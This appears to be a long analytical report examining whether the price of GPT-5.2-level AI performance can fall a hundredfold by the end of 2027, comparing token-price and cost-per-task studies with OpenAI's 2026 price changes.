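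The price gap between open-weight and closed models gives some idea of how much further competition could push prices down. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models, and found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than comparable closed ones. A developer who switches gets a price cut of about tenfold at once, which is half of a hundredfold cut on a logarithmic scale. But the developer can make the switch only once, and it counts towards Altman's forecast only if the forecast covers other companies' models.

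### Why prices within a market tier fall more slowly

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found far lower rates because the study addressed a different question. Du, an economist at Wuhan University, collected the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on 28 March 2026 and compiled 62 "milestone" prices going back to 2020. The main result is that the input price fell 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about 4-fold a year.

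Du then sorted the milestone models into three tiers, according to price and position in the market, and fitted an exponential decline to each:

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life of the price | Fall per year | Variation explained by time (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9 times | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 1.6 times | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2 times | 3% |

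GPT-5.2's input price of $1.75 puts it in the middle tier. If that price fell at the tier's rate, it would be about 74 cents by the end of 2027, less than a 2.5-fold reduction.

The rates are so low because the models in a tier keep improving. Du illustrates the middle tier with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo at $10, GPT-4o at $5 and GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. The price fell 15-fold in 25 months, but GPT-4.1 is also a far better model than GPT-4. Altman's forecast concerns the price of a fixed level of performance, so the relevant customer is one who wanted only GPT-4's quality. That customer could have switched to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Du says outperforms GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and paid 300 times less for input after 23 months, a fall of about 20-fold a year.

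Sorting models by price also hides part of the decline, because a model that becomes cheap enough moves into the tier below, and its low price no longer counts towards the tier it left. Du did not apply the price limits strictly, since he uses GPT-4 at $30 as an example of the middle tier, but any sorting by price makes the decline look smaller.

The fits are also weak, and in the flagship tier time explains almost none of the variation in price. Du attributes this to a premium for reasoning models, which cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. That average covers only four quarters, in which reasoning models ranged from about half the price of other models to 83 times the price. The low figure came when the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at 55 cents, against $15 for OpenAI's o1. That launch does support Du's argument that a high price for a new capability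 can reflect a lack of competition more than a high running cost.

The claim in Du's title also depends on which version of Moore's law is used. Du assumes a halving every two years, but prices in the middle tier have fallen slightly more slowly than they would under the 18-month version that Altman uses.

Du estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell 99.3 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025. That is a 143-fold fall in about two and three-quarter years, or roughly 6-fold a year. The estimate relies on Du's own quality score from 0 to 100, which is a weaker measure than a benchmark result. The yearly rate is close to Epoch AI's rough range for 2026 and well below the pace Altman's forecast requires.

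### What can go wrong with a fixed score

The method doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, which was a minor problem for the older models. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. Where the two differed most, the full cost fell 200-fold a year while the price per token fell 400-fold. But the study excluded reasoning models because they use so many tokens, and GPT-5.2 is a reasoning model.

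For reasoning models, this method can show a price increase when the total cost of reaching the same performance has fallen. Epoch AI's February article compared two models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million that December. The total cost fell to roughly a third, although the price per token roughly tripled.

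A cheap model may also match the target on one test and fall short on others. Phi 4 beat GPT-4 Turbo on the science questions and on two sets of mathematics problems, but in Epoch AI's data it did worse on MMLU and Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 18 cents in February 2025, was the first cheap model to match GPT-4 Turbo on all five. Counting only models that pass all five tests delays the big drop in price by less than two months, and the price then falls about 34-fold a year between the first and last models. The objection is correct but makes little difference here. It could matter more for GPT-5.2, because its customers use it for long jobs with tools, which none of the six benchmarks tested.

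Small differences in score are partly due to chance. When Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the same models on GPQA Diamond, their results differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. Phi 4 scored three points higher than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B matched it, so either model could have been left out of the series if it had done slightly worse.

The most serious weakness is that companies can train models for the tests, deliberately or by accident. If a model's training data includes benchmark questions, its score overstates its ability, and a study may count it as a cheaper equivalent of a model that is actually better. This is a particular concern with small models, which companies often make by distillation, training them to imitate the output of a large model. Epoch AI notes that such models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle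 in other uses.

### Prices since January 2025

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much this problem affects the estimated fall in prices. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. From the scores he estimated a single capability number for each model, and then fitted this equation:

log(price) = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

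The month effects show how the price of a given capability changes over time. Economists use the same approach, called a hedonic index, for computers and other products that improve quickly.

Zhu found that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40 per cent a year, or by a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Using other methods to handle errors in the capability estimates, with and without suspect benchmarks, Zhu estimated that the price fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 a year.

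Six of the nine older benchmarks that Zhu could test for contamination showed signs of it. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998). But under the simplest treatment of errors, it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Contaminated benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly but exaggerate the differences in their performance, which also exaggerates the fall in price.

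Zhu's index covers the whole range of models, so it is not directly comparable with Epoch AI's rates. He also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, which is close to Epoch AI's method. That price fell 1.6-fold a year for models above the median capability of January 2025. It fell 2.3-fold a year for models above the cutoff for the top quarter, though errors in the capability estimates mean the rate could be anywhere from 1.2- to 4.3-fold. Both rates are far below the slowest of Epoch AI's trends.

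Part of the gap comes from where the series start. Epoch AI's series begin with the first model to reach a level, when it has no rivals and its price is usually high. In January 2025, 14 models were already above Zhu's lower threshold and 7 above the higher one, so competition had probably brought their prices down before his series began. GPT-5.2 was a new leading model in January 2026, like the models at the start of Epoch AI's series.

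Zhu's index fell faster in a smaller sample of 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025. It fell about 7-fold over a year, and about 22-fold when he gave more weight to the models that customers used most. The sample covers one year and one marketplace, and the intervals are wide, but it suggests that active buyers may have saved much more than the main index indicates.

The result least favourable to Altman's forecast is that Zhu's main index did not fall from January to July 2026. The central estimate is a rise of about 5 per cent, and the lower end of the interval is a fall of about 17 per cent. At the pace the forecast requires, prices would have fallen to a quarter of their January level in those seven months. But half of the whole decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models arrived, so a flat half-year does not rule out a large drop later.

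Companies rarely reprice the models they already sell. Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell only about 7 per cent a year. If GPT-5.2-level work becomes a hundred times cheaper per token, it will almost certainly be because a new model has replaced GPT-5.2.

### How the rates compare with the required pace

The last column below shows how far prices would fall between the town hall and the end of 2027 if each rate held throughout:

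| Estimate | Data from | Fall per year | Total fall by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Required pace** | | **10.9 times** | **100 times** |
| Epoch AI, median trend | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 times | 1,900 times |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 2023 to 2024 | 40 times | 1,200 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cheapest open-weight models | to mid-2025 | 11.8 times | 117 times |
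| Epoch AI, slowest trend | 2023 to 2024 | 9 times | 69 times |
| Du, constant quality | 2023 to 2025 | 6 times | 32 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all open-weight models | to mid-2025 | 3 to 4 times | 8 to 14 times |
| Zhu, cheapest capable models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.6 to 2.3 times | 2.4 to 5 times |
| Du, middle tier | 2020 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| Zhu, main index | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |

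Every estimate that reaches 100-fold relies on data that end by mid-2025. Only Zhu's series extends into the forecast period, and it shows one of the slowest price declines. A hundredfold fall in the price per token would therefore require a return to conditions similar to those of 2024.

Even that might not be enough, because GPT-5.2 started at a much lower price than GPT-4. Every Epoch AI series ended with a model that cost between 7 and 18 cents per million tokens, whether it began at $60 or $2. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell more than 300-fold, from $37.50 to 12 cents. A fall from GPT-5.2's $4.81 to 12 cents would be only 40-fold. A hundredfold fall would bring the price to 4.8 cents, less than any model in Epoch AI's 2025 data. In March 2026, Du found models from the company Liquid that cost one cent per million tokens. But those models are very small, and for the forecast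 to come true, one of them would have to perform as well as GPT-5.2.

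## Studies of the cost of completing the same task

If a model cost a hundredth as much per token as GPT-5.2 but needed ten times as many tokens for the same answer, a customer's bill would fall only tenfold. This hardly mattered for older models, which mostly answered straight away. Reasoning models vary widely in how many tokens they generate before answering, so several research groups now track the cost of completing a fixed task instead of the price per token. Most of their headline estimates are between a 3-fold and a 65-fold fall per year, and Altman's forecast requires a 10.9-fold fall per year.

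### How reasoning separates price from cost

With input and output priced separately, the cost of one attempt at a task is:

*cost per attempt = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price*

Dividing this by the share of attempts that succeed gives the cost of a correct answer.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 53 to 77 per cent, but also raised the average number of tokens per question from 1,943 to 8,728. The model therefore used about 3,700 tokens for each correct answer without reasoning (1,943 ÷ 0.53) and about 11,300 with it. At the same price per token, each correct answer cost about three times as much with reasoning. The extra cost is worth paying only for questions the model would otherwise get wrong.

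Reasoning usually accounts for most of the cost of a task. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that it made up a median of 94.7 per cent of the cost across runs with reasoning enabled. For GPT-5.5, a successor to GPT-5.2, reasoning's share of the cost on the GPQA Diamond science questions rose from 77 per cent at high effort to 86 per cent at xhigh, and the extra reasoning generally improved accuracy only slightly. Customers can also increase their reasoning costs without much noticing. In *The Price of Thinking* (2026), requests set to high effort cost about one cent more per call, on average, than requests with no effort setting, and their estimated cost per correct answer was also higher.

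The bill for an agent looks different again. An agent sends the whole history of a job back to the model at every step, so most of its tokens are cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens and spending of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, a Chinese model:

| At low thinking effort | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
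| Share of spending | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |

At GPT-5.2's launch prices, a million tokens in this mix would cost about 78 cents, a sixth of the $4.81 blended price. Cached input would account for about a fifth of that cost. If OpenAI cut its prices for fresh input and output a hundredfold but still charged 17.5 cents per million tokens of cached input, the agent's bill would fall less than fivefold. A hundredfold cut for agents therefore depends on the price of cached input, which the studies of list prices leave out.

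In the same experiments, failed attempts could add to the cost of a task. On one software bug, the model succeeded only 47 per cent of the time when it worked at low effort from the raw bug report, so it needed about two attempts per success. Either more thinking or better-structured instructions raised the success rate to 99 per cent or more. The cost of a task therefore depends partly on how the customer uses the model, regardless of OpenAI's prices.

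### An example from hard mathematics

Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, in which o4-mini and GPT-5.2 both solved about 27 per cent of the problems, also gives a yearly rate. The calculation in the table assumes an output price of $4.40 for o4-mini, which is the price that *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) lists for o3-mini, o4-mini's predecessor.

| | o4-mini, high effort (April 2025) | GPT-5.2, low effort (December 2025) | Change |
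|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 43 million | 5 million | 8.6 times fewer |
| Price per million output tokens | $4.40 | $14 | 3.2 times higher |
| Total for output | $189 | $70 | 2.7 times lower |

Epoch AI's own estimate is a roughly threefold saving, which implies an o4-mini price of about $4.90, so the assumption can't be far out.

A 2.7- to 3-fold drop in cost over eight months equals a 4.4- to 5.2-fold drop per year. If costs kept falling at that rate after the town hall, they would be 17 to 24 times lower by the end of 2027.

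This example compares only two models, and neither was necessarily the cheapest way to reach 27 per cent at the time. If a small model from another company could do it for less than $70 in December 2025, the lowest cost had fallen faster than in this example.

### The falling cost of running a benchmark

The MIT FutureTech researchers who had studied open-weight token prices later made this calculation for many more models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) took the token prices of each model's cheapest provider from archived Artificial Analysis pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model had used when Epoch AI tested it. This gave them the cost of running a whole benchmark on each model at different dates between April 2024 and late 2025.

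The study used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME (a mathematics exam for strong high-school students), and SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in published software. Each time a provider changed a model's price, the new price was added as a separate data point. GPQA Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices for 19 models.

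For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(cost of running the benchmark) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time

The logit of a score *s* is log(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). It stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where each point is harder to gain, so going from 90 to 95 per cent counts about as much as going from 50 to 68 per cent. At a constant score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−*β*₂) each year.

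The main results leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier model, because a customer looking for the best deal would not choose it.

| Benchmark | Fall per year, all models | 90% interval | Fall per year, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | too few models |

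Gundlach and colleagues summarize these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost per year. Only the mathematics result exceeds the pace the forecast requires, and it does so narrowly. At the other two rates, costs would fall 20- to 25-fold by the end of 2027. All three intervals include the required pace, but the software interval also includes rising costs. When the researchers put the inferior models back in, the yearly falls shrank to 3.8-, 7.0- and 1.6-fold.

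They give three reasons why they found much slower declines than Epoch AI's study of token prices did: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, included far more models, and used data starting in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. The last reason matters for a forecast about 2026 and 2027 because the early period will not recur.

The cost fell faster at higher levels of performance. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This favors Altman's forecast, because GPT-5.2 was near the top of the range when he made it. But few models had reached the highest scores by 2025, and they had done so recently. The 31-fold rate therefore comes from a short period just after a new level of performance appeared, while Altman's forecast requires fast declines for two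 years in a row.

The researchers revised the paper in 2026. They kept the 5- to 10-fold estimate and added that the cost of running the best model available at each date on these benchmarks had risen 3- to 18-fold a year. They attribute the rise to the large amount of extra computation needed for the last few points of performance. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times more. Together, the two trends explain how customers' bills can grow even if Altman's forecast still comes true. The hundredfold saving would go only to customers who are content with GPT-5.2's level, not to a firm that always moves to the newest model at the highest effort.

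### Algorithms, chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate technical progress from thinner profit margins. They first looked only at open-weight models, as in their study of token prices, and then divided out the yearly improvement in what a dollar of computer hardware can do. The remainder is their estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning all the ways of getting the same result from less computation.

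On the mock AIME, the 11.7-fold yearly fall splits into three factors:

11.7 ≈ 2.5 (closed models falling faster than open ones) × 1.43 (cheaper hardware) × 3.3 (algorithms)

On GPQA Diamond, the same steps give

5.3 ≈ 1.15 × 1.43 × 3.2

Estimated algorithmic progress is about threefold a year on both benchmarks, although the 90 per cent interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Competition appears to matter a good deal in mathematics and hardly at all in science. Its estimated effect is also the least certain of the three factors, because it is the ratio of two rough estimates and would include the effect of any other difference between open and closed models.

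The hardware factor may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30 per cent a year, which gives a factor of 1.43. But according to the title of the Epoch AI article they cite, performance per dollar improves by around 30 per cent a year, which would give a factor of 1.3. Algorithmic progress would then be about 3.5-fold a year on both tests.

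The team's earlier analysis of token prices found that technical progress, excluding better chips, lowered prices for the cheapest open-weight models an average of 11.8-fold a year, much faster than the comparable 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold declines in benchmark costs. The two analyses use different tests and periods, but some of the gap is probably due to reasoning, since newer models often use cheaper tokens but more of them to reach a given score. The same four researchers did both analyses, so neither independently confirms the other.

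*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper about how quickly AI might come to improve itself, treats inference efficiency as the ideal measure of progress. But it gives the lower estimate of 3.2-fold only half the weight in its calculation, and notes that other measures of efficiency are much higher.

If competition lowered prices no further and costs fell only at the open-weight rate of 4.6- or 4.7-fold a year, GPT-5.2-level work would become about 20 times cheaper by the end of 2027. The remaining factor of five would have to come from a cut in OpenAI's margin or from faster progress in chips or algorithms than in the past.

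### The cost of a correct answer

Running a benchmark costs the same whether the answers are right or wrong. The measure that Erol and colleagues proposed, called cost-of-pass, takes failure into account. If a model *m* costs *C* per attempt at a problem *p* and succeeds with probability *R*, its cost-of-pass is

v(*m*, *p*) = *C* ÷ *R*

This is the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

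To avoid infinite costs, the Stanford researchers added a human expert as a fallback. For each problem, they took the cost of the best model or the expert, whichever was cheaper, and averaged these costs over all the problems. They estimated that an expert would charge up to $20 for an AIME problem and $12 for one from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, running each eight times on up to 128 problems per benchmark.

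Between May 2024 and February 2025, this cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. Gundlach and colleagues express these rates as yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold. The MATH-500 figure is more than twice the yearly fall the forecast requires, and the AIME 2024 figure is less than a third of it.

Neither rate should be extrapolated to 2027, because Erol and colleagues fitted a curve, *a*e^(−*bt*) + *c*, that falls towards a floor, *c*. The halving times describe only the part of the cost above that floor, and that part can halve every 2.6 months without the total cost ever falling a hundredfold.

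A bigger problem is that most of the measured cost is the human expert's fee. With GPT-4o as the only model, the average AIME problem cost $14.01, which is consistent with sending 21 of the 30 problems to an expert at $20 each and spending an average of about a cent per problem on the model. With o3-mini as the only model, the average was $2.03, which is consistent with sending 3 problems to the expert. The cost fell because AI could solve more of the problems, whereas Altman was talking about work that GPT-5.2 can already do. The method suits the researchers' aim of measuring the economic value of new models, but it does not measure how fast the price of an existing ability falls.

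Their data do contain a comparison closer to the forecast. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 and o3-mini, a smaller model, on 31 January 2025:

| | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $15/$60 | $1.10/$4.40 |
| MATH-500 score | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| Cost per attempt on MATH-500 | $0.13 | $0.0054 |
| GPQA Diamond score | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| AIME 2024 score | 72.5% | 77.1% |

On MATH-500, the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold in 57 days. The price per token fell by a factor of 13.6, and o3-mini used a little over half as many tokens. On a logarithmic scale, this one release covers more than two thirds of a hundredfold cut. Yearly rates depend heavily on the starting date, since a series that began with o3-mini would miss the whole drop.

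Erol and colleagues also tried their method on Tau-bench, which tests models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, work closer to what the executive at the town hall had in mind. The cost per task fell from $1.22 in May 2024 to 73 cents in January 2025, a rate of about twofold a year. A human costs $2.06 per task. The sample was only 16 tasks, and the human fallback probably makes up much of the remaining 73 cents, so the result is weak evidence of slow progress. It does suggest that costs were falling more slowly for customer service than for competition mathematics.

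### Coding tasks and the choice of line

*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses programming tests, reports the fastest declines. It mainly uses data from WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which a model writes code and improves it over five rounds of feedback. For each accuracy level from 5 to 55 per cent, in steps of five points, it tracks the cost of the cheapest model to reach that level, as a share of the cost when a model first reached it. It then fits one line to all the levels together. As a check, it repeats the analysis on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, for which it has little more than a year of data.

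It fits the line in three ways, with very different results:

| Method | WeirdML halving time | Fall per year | Aider halving time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter in cost only | 2.37 months | 33 times | 2.43 months | 31 times |
| Scatter in both | 1.99 months | 65 times | 1.41 months | 365 times |
| Scatter in time only | 1.67 months | 146 times | 1.03 months | 3,200 times |

The three methods differ in how they account for points that lie off the line. Ordinary least squares treats the date as exact and minimizes the vertical gaps, in cost, while the inverse version treats the cost as exact and minimizes the horizontal gaps, in time. Deming regression, the middle method, allows for errors in both and requires an assumption about their relative size. The three would agree if all the points lay exactly on a line. More scatter makes the ordinary least squares line flatter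 and the inverse line steeper.

The estimates differ more when the line fits the data less well. The shortest halving time divided by the longest equals R², the share of the variation in cost that time explains. R² is about 70 per cent for WeirdML (1.67 ÷ 2.37) but only 42 per cent for Aider, which is why Aider's estimates range from 31-fold to 3,200-fold.

The headline figure of two months comes from the middle method, but ordinary least squares is the better choice here because model release dates are known exactly and the aim is to predict cost from the date. With that method, the two benchmarks give similar rates of 31- to 33-fold a year.

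Even a halving time of 2.37 months may be too fast for a two-year forecast, since it implies that costs fall about 1,100-fold in that time. In the article's best example, the cost per task of matching GPT-4 fell 430-fold, from about 60 cents in June 2023 to 0.14 cents with Llama 3.3 70B in the summer of 2025. More generally, the article reports that the cost of reaching a given accuracy often fell more than 100-fold over the two years. A hundredfold fall in two years is almost exactly what Altman forecast, so the raw data support him more directly than the fitted lines do.

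The analysis has other limitations. It assigns mid-2025 prices to older models, though this makes little difference for closed models, whose prices rarely change. One cheap new model can lower the cost of many accuracy levels at once, so the curves are not independent evidence. The problems are also short, self-contained exercises. SWE-bench Verified is closer to a programmer's job, and Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate for it is a fall in cost of only 4.7-fold a year. Their upper limit, 32-fold, is just below the slowest WeirdML estimate.

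### Estimates from late 2026

The most recent of the broad estimates is also the most favourable to Altman's forecast. It is Epoch AI's September 2026 figure, by Emberson and Roodman, of a 13-fold fall in cost each year. According to Zhu, they looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023 across different models, reasoning settings and token limits. This is the right way to estimate what a careful customer would have to pay, because the cheapest option is sometimes a strong model with a little reasoning and sometimes a weak one with a lot. A customer who leaves every setting at its default will save less.

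The 13-fold rate is an average that includes 2023, when prices fell quickly from a high starting point, so it could be correct for the whole period but too high for 2026.

Zhu tried to measure the recent trend in the cost of completing tasks and could not establish a decline. He multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for capability as in his index of token prices. Of the three versions of the resulting index, one rises about 36 per cent a year from April 2025, another more than doubles each year from September 2025, and the third falls 38 per cent a year from March 2026. The margin of error for each version includes no change.

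Zhu's intervals allow a yearly fall of at most about 4.6-fold, less than half the required pace. This would count against the forecast if the data were better. But Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu's series include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu acknowledges that an index that leaves out most of the cheapest options can't show how fast the lowest cost is falling, and he withdrew the result for completed tasks that he had reported in an earlier version.

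### Which rates are fast enough

If each rate held from the town hall to the end of 2027, the total falls would be:

| Estimate | Data from | Fall per year | Total fall by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML, scatter in cost only | 2023 to 2025 | 33 times | 870 times |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | 2024 to early 2025 | 24.5 times | 480 times |
| Epoch AI, cheapest route | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times | 141 times |
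| Gundlach and colleagues, mock AIME | 2024 to 2025 | 11.7 times | 114 times |
| **Required pace** | | **10.9 times** | **100 times** |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 2024 to 2025 | 5.3 times | 25 times |
| Epoch AI, o4-mini to GPT-5.2 | April to December 2025 | 4.4 to 5.2 times | 17 to 24 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 2024 to 2025 | 4.7 times | 20 times |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 2024 to early 2025 | 3.2 times | 10 times |

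The two estimates from Erol and colleagues deserve the least weight because they mostly reflect how many problems still needed a human. For the same reason, their 3.2-fold rate on the AIME doesn't conflict with the 11.7-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues, which measures something different.

The other estimates suggest that the required pace is achievable, but not easily. Costs have fallen fastest for mathematics and short programming problems, which have answers a computer can check and which companies have trained their models intensively to solve. They have fallen more slowly for science questions and, as far as the limited data show, for repairing real software. A hundredfold cut by the end of 2027 is therefore plausible for a competition problem that GPT-5.2 can solve. For the long jobs that the executive wanted agents to do, the central estimates are much lower: about a 20-fold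 cut at the SWE-bench Verified rate, based on 13 data points, and about a fourfold cut at the customer-service rate, based on 16 tasks.

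## What OpenAI has charged since GPT-5.2

Zhu's price index ends in July 2026 and most of the other studies end earlier, but OpenAI's price list covers the months since. The company released or repriced models at least ten times between March and November 2026. By late September, its cheapest new model cost about 24 times less per token than GPT-5.2, while its best model cost about four times more.

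### The price record

In June 2026, OpenAI changed its naming system so that the number gives a model's generation and the name gives its place in the range. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, Terra as the middle model and Luna as the cheapest. In September the company added Astra, which is more capable and more expensive than Sol.

| Date | Model | List price | Blended | Compared with GPT-5.2 |
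|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75/$14 | $4.81 | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50/$15 | $5.63 | 1.2 times higher |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | $5/$30 | $11.25 | 2.3 times higher |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5/$30 | $11.25 | 2.3 times higher |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50/$15 | $5.63 | 1.2 times higher |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1/$6 | $2.25 | 2.1 times lower |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, new price | $2/$12 | $4.50 | 1.1 times lower |
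| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20/$1.20 | $0.45 | 10.7 times lower |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4/$20 | $8.00 | 1.7 times higher |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10/$50 | $20.00 | 4.2 times higher |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | $4.00 | 1.2 times lower |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10/$0.50 | $0.20 | 24 times lower |
| By October | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | $4.00 | 1.2 times lower |
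| October | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1/$5 | $2.00 | 2.4 times lower |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8/$40 | $16.00 | 3.3 times higher |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2/$10 | $4.00 | 1.2 times lower |

The June dates are for a limited preview. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, set the general release for 9 July.

Most of these prices come from OpenAI's pages. The GPT-5.5 price comes from a developer's blog, *GPT-6 API Developer Guide*, which puts it at exactly double GPT-5.4's price. OpenAI indirectly confirmed this in June, when it described Terra, at $2.50/$15, as "2x cheaper" than GPT-5.5. The November prices come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

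GPT-5.2 itself hasn't become cheaper. In late October OpenAI's rate card for large business customers still listed it at $1.75/$14. This fits Zhu's finding that companies rarely reprice the models they already sell. GPT-5.6 Luna is an exception: OpenAI cut its price by 80 per cent three weeks after its general release.

### The most expensive and the cheapest models

Excluding the Pro versions, the blended price of OpenAI's best model more than doubled between December and April. It stayed there until OpenAI temporarily discounted GPT-5.6 Sol in August, and then rose to $20 with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first new top model since GPT-5.2 to cost less per token than the one it replaced.

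GPT-5.2 Pro, however, cost $21/$168, nearly three times as much per token as Astra, so the per-token price of OpenAI's most expensive option has fallen. But OpenAI has also changed how it charges for this kind of work. According to the forum post on GPT-5.6, "pro" is now a setting that uses more tokens at the model's ordinary rate, so customers pay for some of the extra work through a higher token count instead of a higher price per token.

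OpenAI responded to complaints about Astra's price by arguing that buyers should judge the price of a completed task, not the price per token. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, telling reporters at the launch that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense." Altman made much the same argument in October. The argument has some merit, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens. Still, Astra would have to use less than a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2 to be cheaper for the same job, and a customer who needs only GPT-5.2's quality has little reason to buy Astra.

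The cheapest GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, by contrast, fell in price. Luna's blended price dropped about 11-fold in 88 days, from $2.25 to 20 cents, which is as much as Altman's forecast requires in a year.

Luna's first price was probably too high, though. In a forum thread about the July cuts, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a developer remarked that Luna was now cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an earlier small model, which suggests it hadn't been before. Very cheap tokens were also already available. *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* (2026), which draws on the spending records of companies that use Ramp's corporate payment software, found that in April they were paying about 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5-nano, another small OpenAI model. GPT-6 Luna's price is only remarkable if the model is much better than those small models.

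### How far Luna's price has fallen

| Luna price | Input, compared with GPT-5.2 | Output | Blended | Required fall by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/$6 (26 June) | 1.75 times lower | 2.3 times lower | 2.1 times lower | 2.7 times |
| $0.20/$1.20 (30 July) | 8.75 times lower | 11.7 times lower | 10.7 times lower | 3.4 times |
| $0.10/$0.50 (22 September) | 17.5 times lower | 28 times lower | 24 times lower | 4.8 times |

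Luna was slightly behind the required pace when it launched in June but far ahead by September. If the price fell at a steady rate from the town hall to a hundredfold cut at the end of 2027, it would not reach GPT-6 Luna's 24-fold cut until late May 2027, about eight months after that model arrived.

After the 24-fold fall, the price had to fall about another 4.2-fold to complete the hundredfold fall. OpenAI had a little over 15 months left, so the price needed to fall about threefold a year. Luna's price was unchanged in early December, which has raised the required pace to 3.8-fold a year, still about a third of the original requirement. Luna's input price would have to fall another 5.7-fold to reach 1.75 cents, and its output price another 3.6-fold to reach 14 cents.

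Luna's lower price counts toward the forecast only if Luna is as good as GPT-5.2. If it isn't, and the cheapest OpenAI model that matches GPT-5.2 is GPT-6.1 Terra, the price has fallen only 2.4-fold, compared with the 7.8-fold required by early December. Prices would then have to fall at a rate of about 33-fold a year to meet the forecast. If the cheapest match is GPT-6.2 Sol, the price has hardly changed, since Sol costs slightly more than GPT-5.2 for input and slightly less for output. Whether Luna matches GPT-5.2 makes more difference than any other uncertainty about OpenAI's prices.

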